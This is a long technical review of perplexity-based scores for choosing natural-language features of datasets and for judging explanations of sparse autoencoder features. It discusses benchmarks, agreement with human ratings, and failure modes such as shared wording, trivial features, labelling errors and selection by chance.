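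The larger models for SHP may have overfit their training data. To test this, the researchers trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data and had one model choose the best of several replies. If the other model rated the chosen replies much lower, the first had probably relied on patterns found only in its half. On SHP, the models with five features agreed most closely. On HH-RLHF, selected and expert features gave similar results.

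This study shows that the whole method can produce useful features, but it provides little evidence about the score because it didn't compare the selected features with random picks from the pool. Fifty random features might also have reached about 68%. The jailbreak study has the same limitation. Its 20 selected features did about as well as 500 clusters of human-written tactics, but nobody tested 20 random features.

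### Would a simpler rule do as well?

The score beats random picks, so it carries useful information, but a rule that needs much less compute might work equally well. Bravansky and colleagues didn't compare perplexity with any other non-random way of choosing features from the same pool.

The simplest alternative would be to choose features by frequency. In the test, each class made up 20% of the texts. A feature true of only 5% of the texts, all from one class, has a correlation of 0.46 with that class, because it misses three-quarters of that class's texts. A feature true of 20% could reach a correlation of 1. Random picks probably include many rare features, while selection by mean perplexity favours common ones, because they affect more texts. Some of the improvement could therefore come from choosing features of a suitable frequency rather than from the language model's predictions.

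A fairer control would pair each selected feature with a random one that is true of about the same number of texts. If the selected features still did better, frequency couldn't explain the difference. Other selection rules are also worth testing, such as choosing features that share as few texts as possible, or asking GPT-4o to pick the best ten from the whole pool. None of these needs token probabilities, so a researcher could use them with any closed model.

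The paper doesn't report any perplexities, so it is also unclear how much the selected features improved the predictions. The improvement could be small. If a coherent model assigns a 1% probability to a text being about sport, telling it that the text is about sport saves at most 6.6 bits. On a 300-token text, this is 0.022 bits per token and lowers the perplexity by about 1.5%, for example from 20 to 19.7. Small changes to the wording of a prompt could change the perplexity by a similar amount. It would be useful to know the mean perplexity with no features, with the selected features and with the same number of random features.

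The test is also limited because its labels record only the subject of a text or the type of product. Features about tone or style count only if they happen to differ between classes. This makes the test demanding in some respects, because the score had to find subjects among candidates of many kinds. But the test can't show whether the other selected features are valuable. If five of ten features are about topics and five are about tone, the accuracy depends mostly on the topic features, and the tone features could be important discoveries or useless.

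### Choosing features for a known purpose

A researcher who knows what the features are for can test directly how well they serve that purpose. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses the same greedy search with a different score. The search starts with a model that predicts an outcome, such as whether a project succeeds or whether readers find a review helpful, from ordinary columns of data. In each round, it tries adding each candidate text feature separately and keeps the one that improves the prediction most. It stops when no feature helps or the list is full.

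With this score, a feature that makes the text much easier to predict gets no credit unless it also helps predict the outcome. For example, "is written as a list" might make reviews much easier to predict but have nothing to do with whether readers find them helpful. Perplexity is more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for, but there seems to be little reason to rank features by it once there is an outcome to predict.

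Features can also come from sparse autoencoders. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a method by Movva and colleagues (2025) that passes each document's embedding through a sparse autoencoder and uses a statistical model to select the internal features that best predict a label. A language model puts these features into words only after the selection, so wording can't affect which features are selected, whereas it can when a scorer model has to read each candidate. However, the description may not match the selected feature.

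*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes a similar approach for the social sciences, in which researchers test many concepts from a sparse autoencoder at once. The autoencoder learns these concepts from an outside collection of texts, so researchers don't have to generate new ones for each dataset.

### Features from sparse autoencoders without labels

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model's internal features to explore datasets without labels. They passed each text, whatever its source, through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of 65,536 features were active. About 61,500 of these already had descriptions. One pass through the network therefore checks a text for thousands of features, whereas the method of Bravansky and colleagues requires GPT-4o to process the text again for every ten features.

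Their way of choosing features is also simpler. To compare two datasets, they calculate how often each internal feature occurs in each and look at the largest differences. In a test on film descriptions with known genres, a model compared the top five features with the true difference and gave an average score of 0.75, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. They also applied the method to chatbot replies and found that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. The method used between an eighth and a half as many tokens as prompting a language model to find the differences.

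Selecting features by perplexity doesn't require a second dataset, because the scorer model's expectations take its place. This is useful when no suitable comparison dataset exists. But nobody can inspect those expectations directly, whereas a researcher with two datasets can read both and check a difference in frequency by counting.

The two methods also differ in their ability to find rare features. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts with unusual combinations of features, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary texts, and their method found the combinations. The method of Bravansky and colleagues would exclude a feature that occurs in only ten of 1,000 texts because its threshold is 5%, although a researcher could lower that threshold.

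But an autoencoder's dictionary is fixed before anyone looks at the new data, so no selection method can recover a pattern the dictionary doesn't cover, whereas GPT-4o can describe any pattern it detects. The existing feature descriptions are also unreliable enough that Jiang and colleagues had a model rewrite them for the top 200 features when they compared chatbots.

In one case, they went further than a test against labels. They noticed that in the training data for Tulu-3, an open-weight model, replies to mathematical prompts often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never did. The pattern mattered for the model's behaviour, even though no existing label would have recorded it. The same kind of experiment could test features that a researcher has selected from training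 data by perplexity.

### Listing features without selecting them

*LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, a later project posted on the Alignment Forum, left out the selection step. A language model lists 10 to 20 notable features for each part of a chat transcript. The method groups similar features into clusters, and a model names each cluster after reading 100 examples. The researchers applied this to 100,000 transcripts, compared with 1,000 texts in the largest experiments by Bravansky and colleagues.

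This produced about 20,000 features, so the researchers still needed a way to choose which ones to read. They had a language model rate, from 1 to 100, how interesting each cluster would be to a safety researcher. This rating can reflect what people care about, which perplexity can't, but it doesn't measure how much of the data a feature explains. A bizarre behaviour in a handful of transcripts may deserve a high rating but barely affect the average perplexity.

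In a comment on the post, a mentor of the 2025 perplexity project recommends its approach for finding the features that best explain a dataset, and calls it "kind of a natural language PCA". Principal component analysis summarises numerical data by finding the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The greedy search similarly looks for the feature that helps most, given those already on the list. Unlike PCA, though, it is not guaranteed to find the best features by its own measure.

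The post also proposes a test for comparing all these methods. A researcher would use each method to write a report on how a model behaves, give the report to a second language model, and measure how well the second model predicts the first model's replies to new prompts. This is close to the reconstruction score, with the whole report as the description and the replies as the text. The commenter points out that one could also search directly for the report that scores best.

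## Does the score work for features inside a neural network?

Explanations of internal features are easier to check than descriptions of a dataset, because running the network shows which texts activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues used this information in a version of the reconstruction score that they call surprisal scoring. The score agreed only weakly with human ratings, and the group mostly used other scores in later papers.

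### How surprisal scoring works

The researchers checked whether an explanation saved more bits on texts that activate the internal feature than on texts that don't, measuring the savings against the placebo. The scorer model was the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. When they compared several scores, they used 100 texts of each kind. They drew equal numbers of activating texts from ten levels of activation strength, so an explanation that fits only the strongest activations scores worse.

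The final score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of all pairs of one activating and one non-activating text in which the explanation saves more bits on the activating text, with ties counted as half. Suppose an explanation saves 5, 3 and 1 bits on three activating texts, and 2, 0 and −1 bits on three non-activating texts. The 5 and 3 are each larger than all three non-activating values, and the 1 is larger than two of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An explanation that doesn't help tell the two groups apart scores about 0.5.

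An explanation can't raise its score by helping equally on all texts. If every saving in this example were 15 bits larger, the activating text would still have the larger saving in 8 of the 9 pairs. Average perplexity would fall, though, so the explanation would look better by that measure.

The placebo is still necessary because some texts are easy to predict after any prompt. If the non-activating texts included a lot of standard legal wording, they would have low surprisal whatever the explanation, and would rank above the activating texts on surprisal alone. Subtracting each text's surprisal with the placebo removes this difference in predictability.

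The AUROC also ignores how large the savings are. Savings of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits on activating texts and 0, 0 and −0.1 on others give a perfect score of 1, although the explanation barely affects the predictions. The score therefore no longer measures compression, and an explanation can score well even if it never saves as many bits as it takes to encode. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for an explanation's length in any of their scores, although they consider shorter explanations more useful.

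### Four other scores

The older standard is simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023. A language model reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations. Paulo and colleagues introduced three cheaper alternatives along with surprisal scoring:

- In detection, a model reads the explanation and several texts and decides which texts activate the feature.
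- In fuzzing, some tokens in each text have marks around them, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.
- In embedding scoring, a small model computes embeddings of the explanation and the texts, and the score is an AUROC that shows whether activating texts are more similar to the explanation than other texts are.

Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B and 100 texts per feature would cost an estimated $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. Embedding scoring would cost about $50 because its model has only 400 million parameters.

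### How well do the scores agree?

Paulo and colleagues calculated all five scores for 800 explanations of internal features from Gemma 2 9B. They also compared the scores with the human ratings of 81 explanations, which covered 700 texts in total. The table shows rank correlations:

| Score | Correlation with surprisal scoring | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.79 | 0.32 |
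| Detection | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Surprisal | | 0.34 |

Surprisal scores correlate only weakly with human ratings. They agree most with embedding scores, which also correlate weakly with human ratings, and least with fuzzing and simulation scores, which correlate much more strongly. The gap between the correlations for surprisal (0.34) and fuzzing (0.69) is unlikely to be due to chance. With 81 explanations, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.13 to 0.52 for surprisal and 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing.

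In the paper's table, simulation's correlations with the other four scores average 0.41, compared with 0.47 for surprisal. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's description of surprisal as the score that correlates least with the others.

Using human ratings as the standard also favours some scoring methods over others. People gave the top grade when an explanation described the active tokens, which is close to what fuzzing and simulation measure. They graded one text at a time, so an explanation could get high grades even if it would also fit many texts on which the feature is inactive. Surprisal scoring penalises such explanations, which could account for some of its disagreement with the raters.

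### Topics and tokens

The pattern most likely arises because surprisal scoring mainly tests whether an explanation captures the topic of a text, while fuzzing and simulation test whether it identifies the active tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a feature is active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its explanation, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The model identified the right verbs when they were marked, but without marks it couldn't identify which sentences activated the feature. Another explanation, about words for movement or progression, scored 0.74 on embedding but only 0.04 on simulation. Many of the activating texts did mention movement, but the model picked the wrong words in them.

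An explanation of a single word affects only one or two tokens in a text, and random changes on the other tokens can hide that effect. Suppose that the bits saved vary randomly between texts with a standard deviation of σ, and that an explanation saves m bits more on activating texts than on others. If the variation follows a normal distribution, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

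where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the surprisal of each token shifts by about half a bit at random, σ is about 2.8 bits for a 32-token text. An explanation that saves 2 bits on one token then has an AUROC of 0.69. An explanation of the topic that saves only 0.2 bits on each of 30 tokens saves 6 bits in total, which gives an AUROC of 0.93. These numbers are invented, but they show why a perfectly accurate explanation of one word can score worse than a rough description of a topic.

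Noise in surprisal scoring, a second possible explanation, doesn't seem to be the main problem. Surprisal scores have a correlation of 0.79 with embedding scores, which is too high for a score that is mostly random error, unless both methods make the same errors on the same texts.

Paulo and colleagues say that their setup for surprisal scoring could be improved. One option would be to compare the total bits saved on the active tokens, which are known from running the network, with the bits saved on the remaining tokens. This would test whether the explanation applies where the feature is active. For now, there isn't much reason to prefer surprisal scoring to embedding scoring, which ranks explanations similarly, agrees with people about equally well and uses a model less than a hundredth of the size.

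### Explaining what a feature does

All of these scores test whether an explanation matches the texts that activate a feature, but some features are easier to explain by their effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. For such features they introduced intervention scoring, which reverses surprisal scoring by having the scorer model read text that the network generated and predict the explanation.

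The researchers take 30 prompts for each feature and cut each one off at the first token that activates it. The network continues each prompt for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature's activation increased. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, then reads the result, followed by a sentence stating that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The researchers record the probability of the explanation as the missing word or phrase:

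$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 P(z \mid i) - \log_2 P(z \mid g)\big]$$

Here z is the explanation, i is the text generated with the feature increased, and g is the text generated normally. If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 1/64 after i and 1/512 after g, the difference is 3 bits.

For a scorer that follows Bayes's rule, this is closely related to the bits saved by a description, because

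$$\log_2\frac{P(z \mid i)}{P(z \mid g)} = \log_2\frac{P(i \mid z)}{P(i)} - \log_2\frac{P(g \mid z)}{P(g)}$$

The right-hand side is the number of bits the explanation saves on the altered text minus the number it saves on the normal text. Real models only approximate the rule, so the two directions can give different results. The practical advantage of predicting the explanation is that the scorer has to predict only a few tokens, all of which concern the explanation.

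A strong enough intervention can make a network repeat one word, which is trivial to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how much each changes the network's next-token probabilities. At equal strength, features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than features from a random one, and real explanations scored higher than explanations shuffled between features. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features with poor explanations of their inputs had clear effects on the output. A low surprisal score can likewise mean that the explanation describes the feature's inputs when the score tests its effects on the output, or the reverse.

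Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe intervention scoring as a way to refine explanations that still rest on correlations. That seems slightly unfair, since the explanations in this experiment came only from how the intervention changed next-token probabilities. Their own method uses the network's weights to calculate which tokens a feature makes more likely, without running any text through the network. It found a clear group of related tokens for about a quarter of the features in two versions of Gemma 2. In 88% to 100% of cases in tests on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, switching off such a feature changed how strongly the network favored the predicted token more than switching off a comparable feature did. The method doesn't rely on a scorer model to interpret English, but it leaves most features without a description.

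### Putting the explanation back into the network

Surprisal scoring measures how well a separate model predicts a text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead measured how well the studied network predicts the text when a layer's activations are replaced with ones reconstructed from explanations. They predicted each feature's activations from its explanation, used the autoencoder's decoder to turn these predictions into layer activations, and ran the rest of the network on the result. More accurate explanations should raise the network's surprisal less.

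This test penalises explanations that are too broad or too narrow, because both put wrong values into the network. It also gives more weight to errors that affect the network's predictions. Surprisal scoring weights every feature equally, even one the network hardly uses.

The explanations in this experiment were short token patterns rather than English sentences, because checking the precision of English sentences with a large model would have taken too much compute. A program found the patterns by shortening each activating text from the front until the feature lost more than half of its strength, then checking which remaining tokens could be replaced without deactivating the feature. On GPT-2 small, these patterns preserved more of the network's performance than explanations based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens. Larger autoencoders did better, as did those with fewer active features.

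Such results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Gao and colleagues put a 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, using its true activations and no explanations. This recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when the layer's activations are set to zero, but the resulting surprisal matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Setting the layer to zero does so much damage that almost any replacement would recover most of the loss.

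In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the test with English explanations. They replaced part of one layer in Pythia 160M, a small research model, with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, 32 of them active on each token. Llama 3 8B read each feature's explanation and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature should activate on the last token of a text. Rating every feature on 10,000 texts therefore took about 328 million predictions.

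Using the explanations was about as bad as setting the layer's output to zero. The network's loss rose to that of a version of Pythia trained on only 10% to 15% of its data. The transcoder alone, without any explanations, had already raised the loss to that of a version trained on 25%.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to false positives. On average, predictions based on the explanations correctly marked about 80% of inactive features as inactive. Each token has 32,736 inactive features and only 32 active ones, so the remaining 20% amounts to about 6,500 false activations. Even 99% accuracy on inactive features would leave more than 300. Correcting the predictions to match how rarely the real features are active removed many false activations, but also many true ones.

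The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the activating texts are, so it can look respectable even when most predicted activations are wrong. If the yes-or-no predictions from an explanation are right for 80% of activating texts and 80% of other texts, the AUROC is 0.8. In this network, the same accuracy would give about 26 correct predictions of activation per token and 6,500 wrong ones.

The scores that take less compute still helped identify the better explanations. Explanations with higher detection scores missed fewer active features and produced fewer false activations. Using the best-scoring explanations also did less damage than using random ones. A more capable model than Llama 3 8B might improve the results, but it couldn't supply details that the explanations leave out.

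### What replaced surprisal scoring?

Paulo and colleagues used fuzzing, detection and embedding, rather than surprisal scoring, in their own experiments on how to write better explanations. They considered these three scores quick to calculate and easy to interpret. Later work from the same group, including *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), uses detection and fuzzing. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the guide to the group's Delphi software, still includes surprisal scoring, but its example command runs only detection. The forum post *automating interpretability with agents 2* calls Delphi the current standard for labelling features and mentions detection and fuzzing as its scores.

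Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, but the newer evidence doesn't clearly favour it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for internal features. Most of the activating examples had their strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over the activating and non-activating examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanation. The website hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. Part of that reconstruction is uncertain, but a rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on that part and did almost as well.

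The language models rarely followed the middle-token clue in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer, so they may not have used it. A scorer that ignored the explanations would also be unlikely to agree with human raters, unless the features with the most obvious marks happened to have the best explanations. Still, a high fuzzing score alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Surprisal scoring and detection don't have this particular problem, because their texts contain no marks.

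van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether scores stay the same when researchers change arbitrary details. They looked at simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth measure, purity, but not surprisal. Their reliability measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. When they reworded the explanations, reliability was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection in the two networks they studied, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. When they drew a new sample of activating texts, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07 for detection and to around zero for simulation. The averages over many features hardly changed, so these scores are better suited to judging a whole set of explanations than to picking the best ones. Surprisal scoring also depends on a sample of texts and would need the same test.

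Even a reliable score may not identify the features that most affect the network's performance. Quirke and colleagues grouped features by fuzzing score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and switched off one group at a time. The network's loss rose by almost the same amount for nearly all groups. Only two groups, both with very high scores, had a larger effect.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to explain a feature from its direction inside the network, without reading any activating texts. Meng, Guo and colleagues measured how often another model judged its explanations to agree with those on Neuronpedia. They point out that agreement doesn't make an explanation correct, since the existing explanations are guesses based on activating texts.

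Other work makes the comparison between activating and non-activating texts harder. Random non-activating texts are usually about something else, so even a vague explanation can tell them apart from activating ones. For example, the explanation "American football" distinguishes texts about tight ends from a random recipe, but not from texts about other players. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore also tests detection on texts that activate a similar feature but not the one under study.

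The discrimination score in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) uses only such texts. For each of several similar features, it pairs a text that activates only the feature under study with one that activates only the similar feature. The score is the share of pairs in which a language model, given the explanation, rates the first text as more likely to activate the feature. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, this takes about 32 times as much computation as detection. Bits saved could replace the model's judgement, because the score only requires a number for how well the explanation fits each text.

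## When does perplexity fall for the wrong reason?

A description can make a text easier to predict without telling a reader anything about it. In the whale example from Egan and colleagues, a nonsensical summary improved the model's predictions 41% as much as a good one did. Features have the same problem, and searching hundreds of candidates makes it worse because the search keeps whatever scores well, regardless of why. A researcher can catch most of these errors by scoring the feature again with one thing changed.

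### Words that the description shares with the text

Language models raise the probability of words that have already appeared in their input. Suppose the first "retriever" in a text takes 12 bits without a description and 2 bits after the description "mentions a golden retriever". The description saves 10 bits on that word even if it doesn't change the model's predictions for the rest of the text. It saves little on later mentions, because the word has already appeared in the text.

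GPT-4o writes each candidate feature after reading a particular text, so the features easily pick up that text's wording. Three of the features that Bravansky and colleagues selected quote words directly: "implies uncertainty with 'I think'", "implies flexibility with 'likely' and 'probably'", and one about the contraction "you're". These may be useful observations, but their scores could come entirely from the quoted words.

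Repetition can also lower the score of a true statement. One feature on the HH-RLHF list is that the reply lacks the phrase "or severely impaired in some way". *Prompts have evil twins* by Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) cites research that found models handle negated prompts badly, so this statement may make the phrase more likely.

Paraphrasing a description separates the effect of its wording from the effect of its meaning. If "mentions a golden retriever" saves 14 bits and "mentions a popular breed of family dog" saves 5, up to 9 bits came from the shared words. Some of the difference may instead come from detail the paraphrase lost, so averaging over several paraphrases is better. A researcher can also count only the bits saved on words that don't occur in the description in any form. This second test is too strict for a feature like "I think", which is defined by the words it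 quotes.

### Any added text changes the predictions

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) deleted one token of a prompt at a time and measured how much the probabilities of the model's continuations changed. They gave a small model trained on children's stories the prompt "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." Deleting the full stop had an effect of 17.8, compared with 1.1 for "Bob" and 0.9 for "picture". The full stop also had the largest effect in a prompt for the larger Pythia 1.4B, at 4.0 compared with 1.7 for "book". The full stop carries no information about the topic, and probably matters because it is the last token and marks the end of a sentence. Two descriptions that differ only in their final punctuation could therefore get quite different scores.

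The 2023 paper cites Webson and Pavlick (2022), who found that when a prompt included solved examples, replacing its instructions with irrelevant text often didn't make the answers worse.

A placebo description should match the real one in length, layout and punctuation. A stricter control is to shuffle the feature lists, so that each text gets the list of another text from the same dataset. The shuffled lists have the same style and vocabulary as the real ones, and the only difference is that each is paired with a text it wasn't written for.

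In an earlier example, a text took 400 bits with nothing before it, 385 after an uninformative sentence, and 370 after its own description. Suppose it takes 376 bits after another text's description. Of the 30 bits its own description saves, 15 then come from having any sentence there, 9 from hints about the kind of text in the dataset, and 6 from the features of this text. Someone describing the dataset as a whole can count both the 9 bits and the 6, but only the 6 count for someone studying how the texts differ.

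Paulo and colleagues ran a similar control on three of their scores (fuzzing, detection and embedding) by giving internal features randomly chosen explanations. The medians fell from 0.76, 0.74 and 0.68 respectively with the real explanations to 0.51 for all three, where guessing would give 0.5.

### Features that are true of almost everything

The 50 features that Bravansky and colleagues selected for SHP, the dataset of Reddit replies, include "includes punctuation marks", "lacks phonetic guidance" and "ends with a non-alphabetic character". Their method selected the feature about non-alphabetic endings fourth, just before "lacks a question mark in the title". On HH-RLHF, it selected "lacks technical details about fire ignition methods" second, and later added "lacks detailed comparisons to other building collapses" and "lacks detailed descriptions of olive oil benefits".

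These statements make sense as comparisons. If GPT-4o compares a reply with five others and one of them praises olive oil, not mentioning olive oil sets the reply apart. Outside that comparison, "does not mention olive oil" is true of nearly every text.

A feature that applies to very many texts can still score well because even a tiny effect on each one adds up. The effect may have nothing to do with the feature's content. For example, "Ends with a non-alphabetic character" provides information only about the end of the reply. If the model already gives such an ending a 90% probability, this information saves at most about 0.15 bits per reply, probably too little to outscore hundreds of other candidates.

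The fixed prompt is a more likely explanation. It asks for a reply that "follows the rules below" even when the list of rules is empty. The first feature that applies to a text fixes this mismatch, whatever the feature says, and a feature that is true of everything fixes it for every text. This would favour trivial features in the early rounds, where several of them appear.

Bravansky and colleagues left a feature out of their preference models if its ratings had a standard deviation below 1. But by then, such features had already taken places on the list and influenced which features the method chose after them.

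Comparing texts that have a feature with texts that lack it can reveal that the feature is trivial. Surprisal scoring makes this comparison for internal features. If "lacks phonetic guidance" saves 4 bits on ordinary replies and also 4 bits on dictionary entries full of phonetic symbols, the saving doesn't come from the feature's content. When almost every text in the dataset has the feature, similar texts without it have to come from elsewhere.

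A feature can be true of every text in a dataset and still be informative. In a collection of book reviews, "is a review of a book" is true of every text and is also the most useful thing to know. Giving the model this feature would lower its perplexity on the book reviews but raise it on reviews of blenders.

### Wrong labels

The score assumes that the labelling model has correctly marked which texts have a feature. Its mistakes distort the scores of rare features most. Suppose a feature is true of 25 texts out of 500 and the labelling model is right 95% of the time, whether or not the feature is present. It will correctly mark about 24 of the 25, but it will also mark about 24 of the other 475, so about half of the marked texts won't have the feature. If the statement saves 8 bits where it is true and adds 3 where it is false, the average saving on the marked texts is 2.5 bits instead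 of 8. For a feature true of half the texts, the same error rate would make only 5% of the marks wrong.

At this error rate, a feature that is true of no text would be marked as true of about 25 texts, or 5% of the dataset. About half of such features would therefore pass the frequency threshold of Bravansky and colleagues.

Some of the features have no clear truth value, but the labelling prompt tells GPT-4o to answer anyway. "Has a more inquisitive tone" and "uses a more dismissive tone" come from comparing several texts, but GPT-4o is shown only one, so it has no baseline for the comparison. The SHP list also mentions a question mark in the title, although Reddit replies don't have titles.

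Labelling mistakes can also raise a feature's score if they follow a pattern. If the labelling model answers "yes" to "has a more inquisitive tone" whenever it finds a question mark, perplexity may fall only because knowing about question marks helps the language model predict the text.

The simplest check is to read about 50 texts marked as having the feature and 50 that are not. A researcher can also have a second model label the texts, one feature per request, and then recalculate the score using only the texts on which both models agree. If the reduction in perplexity per text grows, labeling errors had lowered the score of a good feature. If it disappears, the original score depended on the disputed texts.

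### The best of 500 worthless candidates

Even a worthless statement changes the surprisal of each text slightly, and some will lower it by chance. Suppose the change varies randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 bits per text. For a candidate that is true of 25 texts, the total change then has a standard deviation of 3 × √25 = 15 bits.

If these totals follow a normal distribution, a single candidate has a 0.135% chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the mean. Among 500 independent candidates, the chance that at least one does so is

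$$1-(1-0.00135)^{500}\approx 0.49$$

The best of 500 worthless candidates is therefore typically about three standard deviations above the mean. In this example, it would seem to save about 45 bits, or 1.8 bits on each of its 25 texts. The best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above. Real candidates overlap, which lowers these figures somewhat, but the uneven weighting in mean perplexity can raise them.

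The top 50 of the 500 would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, an apparent saving of 26 bits each. Stopping when no candidate lowers perplexity does not prevent this, because about half of all worthless candidates lower it by chance. Even a good feature that ranks first among 500 has usually benefited from chance, so its measured saving tends to be too high.

Researchers can correct for this luck by scoring the selected features on held-out texts, where a worthless feature doesn't lower perplexity on average. They have to set the held-out texts aside before GPT-4o writes any candidate features, since a candidate written about a text tends to fit that text. Bravansky and colleagues proposed and selected features on the same texts. Their tests with class labels offer some protection, because they didn't use the labels to select features, but these tests can't show whether a particular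 feature would lower perplexity on new texts.

Scoring a rare feature takes many held-out texts. In a set of 250, a feature found in 5% of texts applies to only about 12, so its average saving has a standard error of about 0.9 bits. It would have to save about 1.7 bits per text to stand out clearly from zero. With 100 texts that have the feature, 0.6 bits would be enough.

If there are too few texts to split, the researcher can shuffle each candidate's marks among the texts, rerun the first round of selection and record the best score. Repeating this 20 times gives a rough idea of how high a score can get by chance. A threshold based on these scores may be slightly too low, because shuffling puts false statements in front of texts, and false statements tend to raise perplexity.

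### Overlapping features

An important feature can score low because it overlaps with one the method has already picked. Suppose that "lacks descriptive imagery" saves 40 bits alone, "contains few vivid details" saves 38, and the two together save 41. Whichever one the method picks first, the other will save at most 3 more bits.

Removing one feature at a time from the finished list doesn't solve the problem. Removing only the first loses 3 bits and removing only the second loses 1, so a researcher could conclude that neither matters and delete both, which would lose 41. Averaging what each feature adds when they are added in different orders is fairer. This gives 21.5 bits to the first and 19.5 to the second, which add up to 41. Grouping near-synonyms and scoring each group as a whole is simpler and usually enough.

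The method can also select two features that mean nearly the same thing. For SHP, Bravansky and colleagues got "lacks descriptive imagery or sensory details" in round 23 and "lacks descriptive imagery" in round 25. The second feature would barely lower the perplexity of a model that handled information consistently. It may have scored well because repeating a point makes a prompted model follow it more closely, because GPT-4o marked the two features as present in different texts, or by chance.

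The opposite problem affects features that help only in combination. Imagine interviews with players after football matches, where home teams won half the time and half the players are from the home team. Neither "the speaker plays for the home team" nor "the home team won" helps predict whether the speaker is happy, but knowing both is enough to predict it. Because neither feature helps on its own, a greedy search might never pick either.

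Testing all pairs would find such combinations, but 500 candidates form 124,750 pairs. Testing only pairs among the 50 best candidates reduces this to 1,225, but could miss features that are useful only in combination. Someone who knows the subject can often suggest better pairs to test.

### The scorer model's own habits

A scorer model may have memorised some of the texts. The DBpedia texts come from Wikipedia, which is common training material. A description barely lowers perplexity if the first words of a text are enough for the model to recall the rest, but it can lower perplexity a great deal if the model recalls the text only when given the description. A name in the description might reduce a 200-token article from 500 bits to 50, although the same description would remove only 20 bits if the model had not been trained on the article.

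Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, filtered out passages the model might have memorized. They had the model continue passages from Wikipedia and compared each continuation with the real one using BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. They then removed passages that scored above 0.1. This filter and a minimum continuation length reduced 25,000 passages to 5,000. The same filter would work for a dataset of texts. Another option is to use only texts written after the model's training data ends.

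Bravansky and colleagues switched from Llama to Mistral for jailbreaks because of refusals. Refusals are easier to detect because they mainly affect the opening words. If most of the drop in perplexity comes from the first few tokens, the description may have changed only the probability the model gives to a refusal. Scoring the text without its first ten tokens would show this.

Mistral had difficulty with jailbreaks it had generated itself, which is a reason to choose a scorer model that didn't generate the texts. Repeating the whole calculation with a scorer from another developer tests for all these habits together. But models trained on similar data may share some of them, so agreement between two scorers is only moderate evidence that the results don't depend on these habits.

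### Searching for the highest score

All the failures so far can occur with a fixed list of candidates. A search over all token strings can fail much worse, because it can find text that lowers perplexity but means nothing to a person.

Melamed and colleagues showed this in 2023. They had Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, write 100 documents from a prompt, then searched for the prompt that made those documents most probable. Maximizing that probability is equivalent to maximizing total bits saved with one description for the whole collection. Their search algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacements would raise the probability, tries a random sample of them, keeps the best and repeats.

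For "Describe the star formation process", the search produced a string that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "of stars efect". For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the documents and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. It suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The table shows how much log-probability the average document loses when each result replaces the original prompt, so lower is better:

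| Original prompt | GPT-4's suggestion | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 15.9 | 1.6 |

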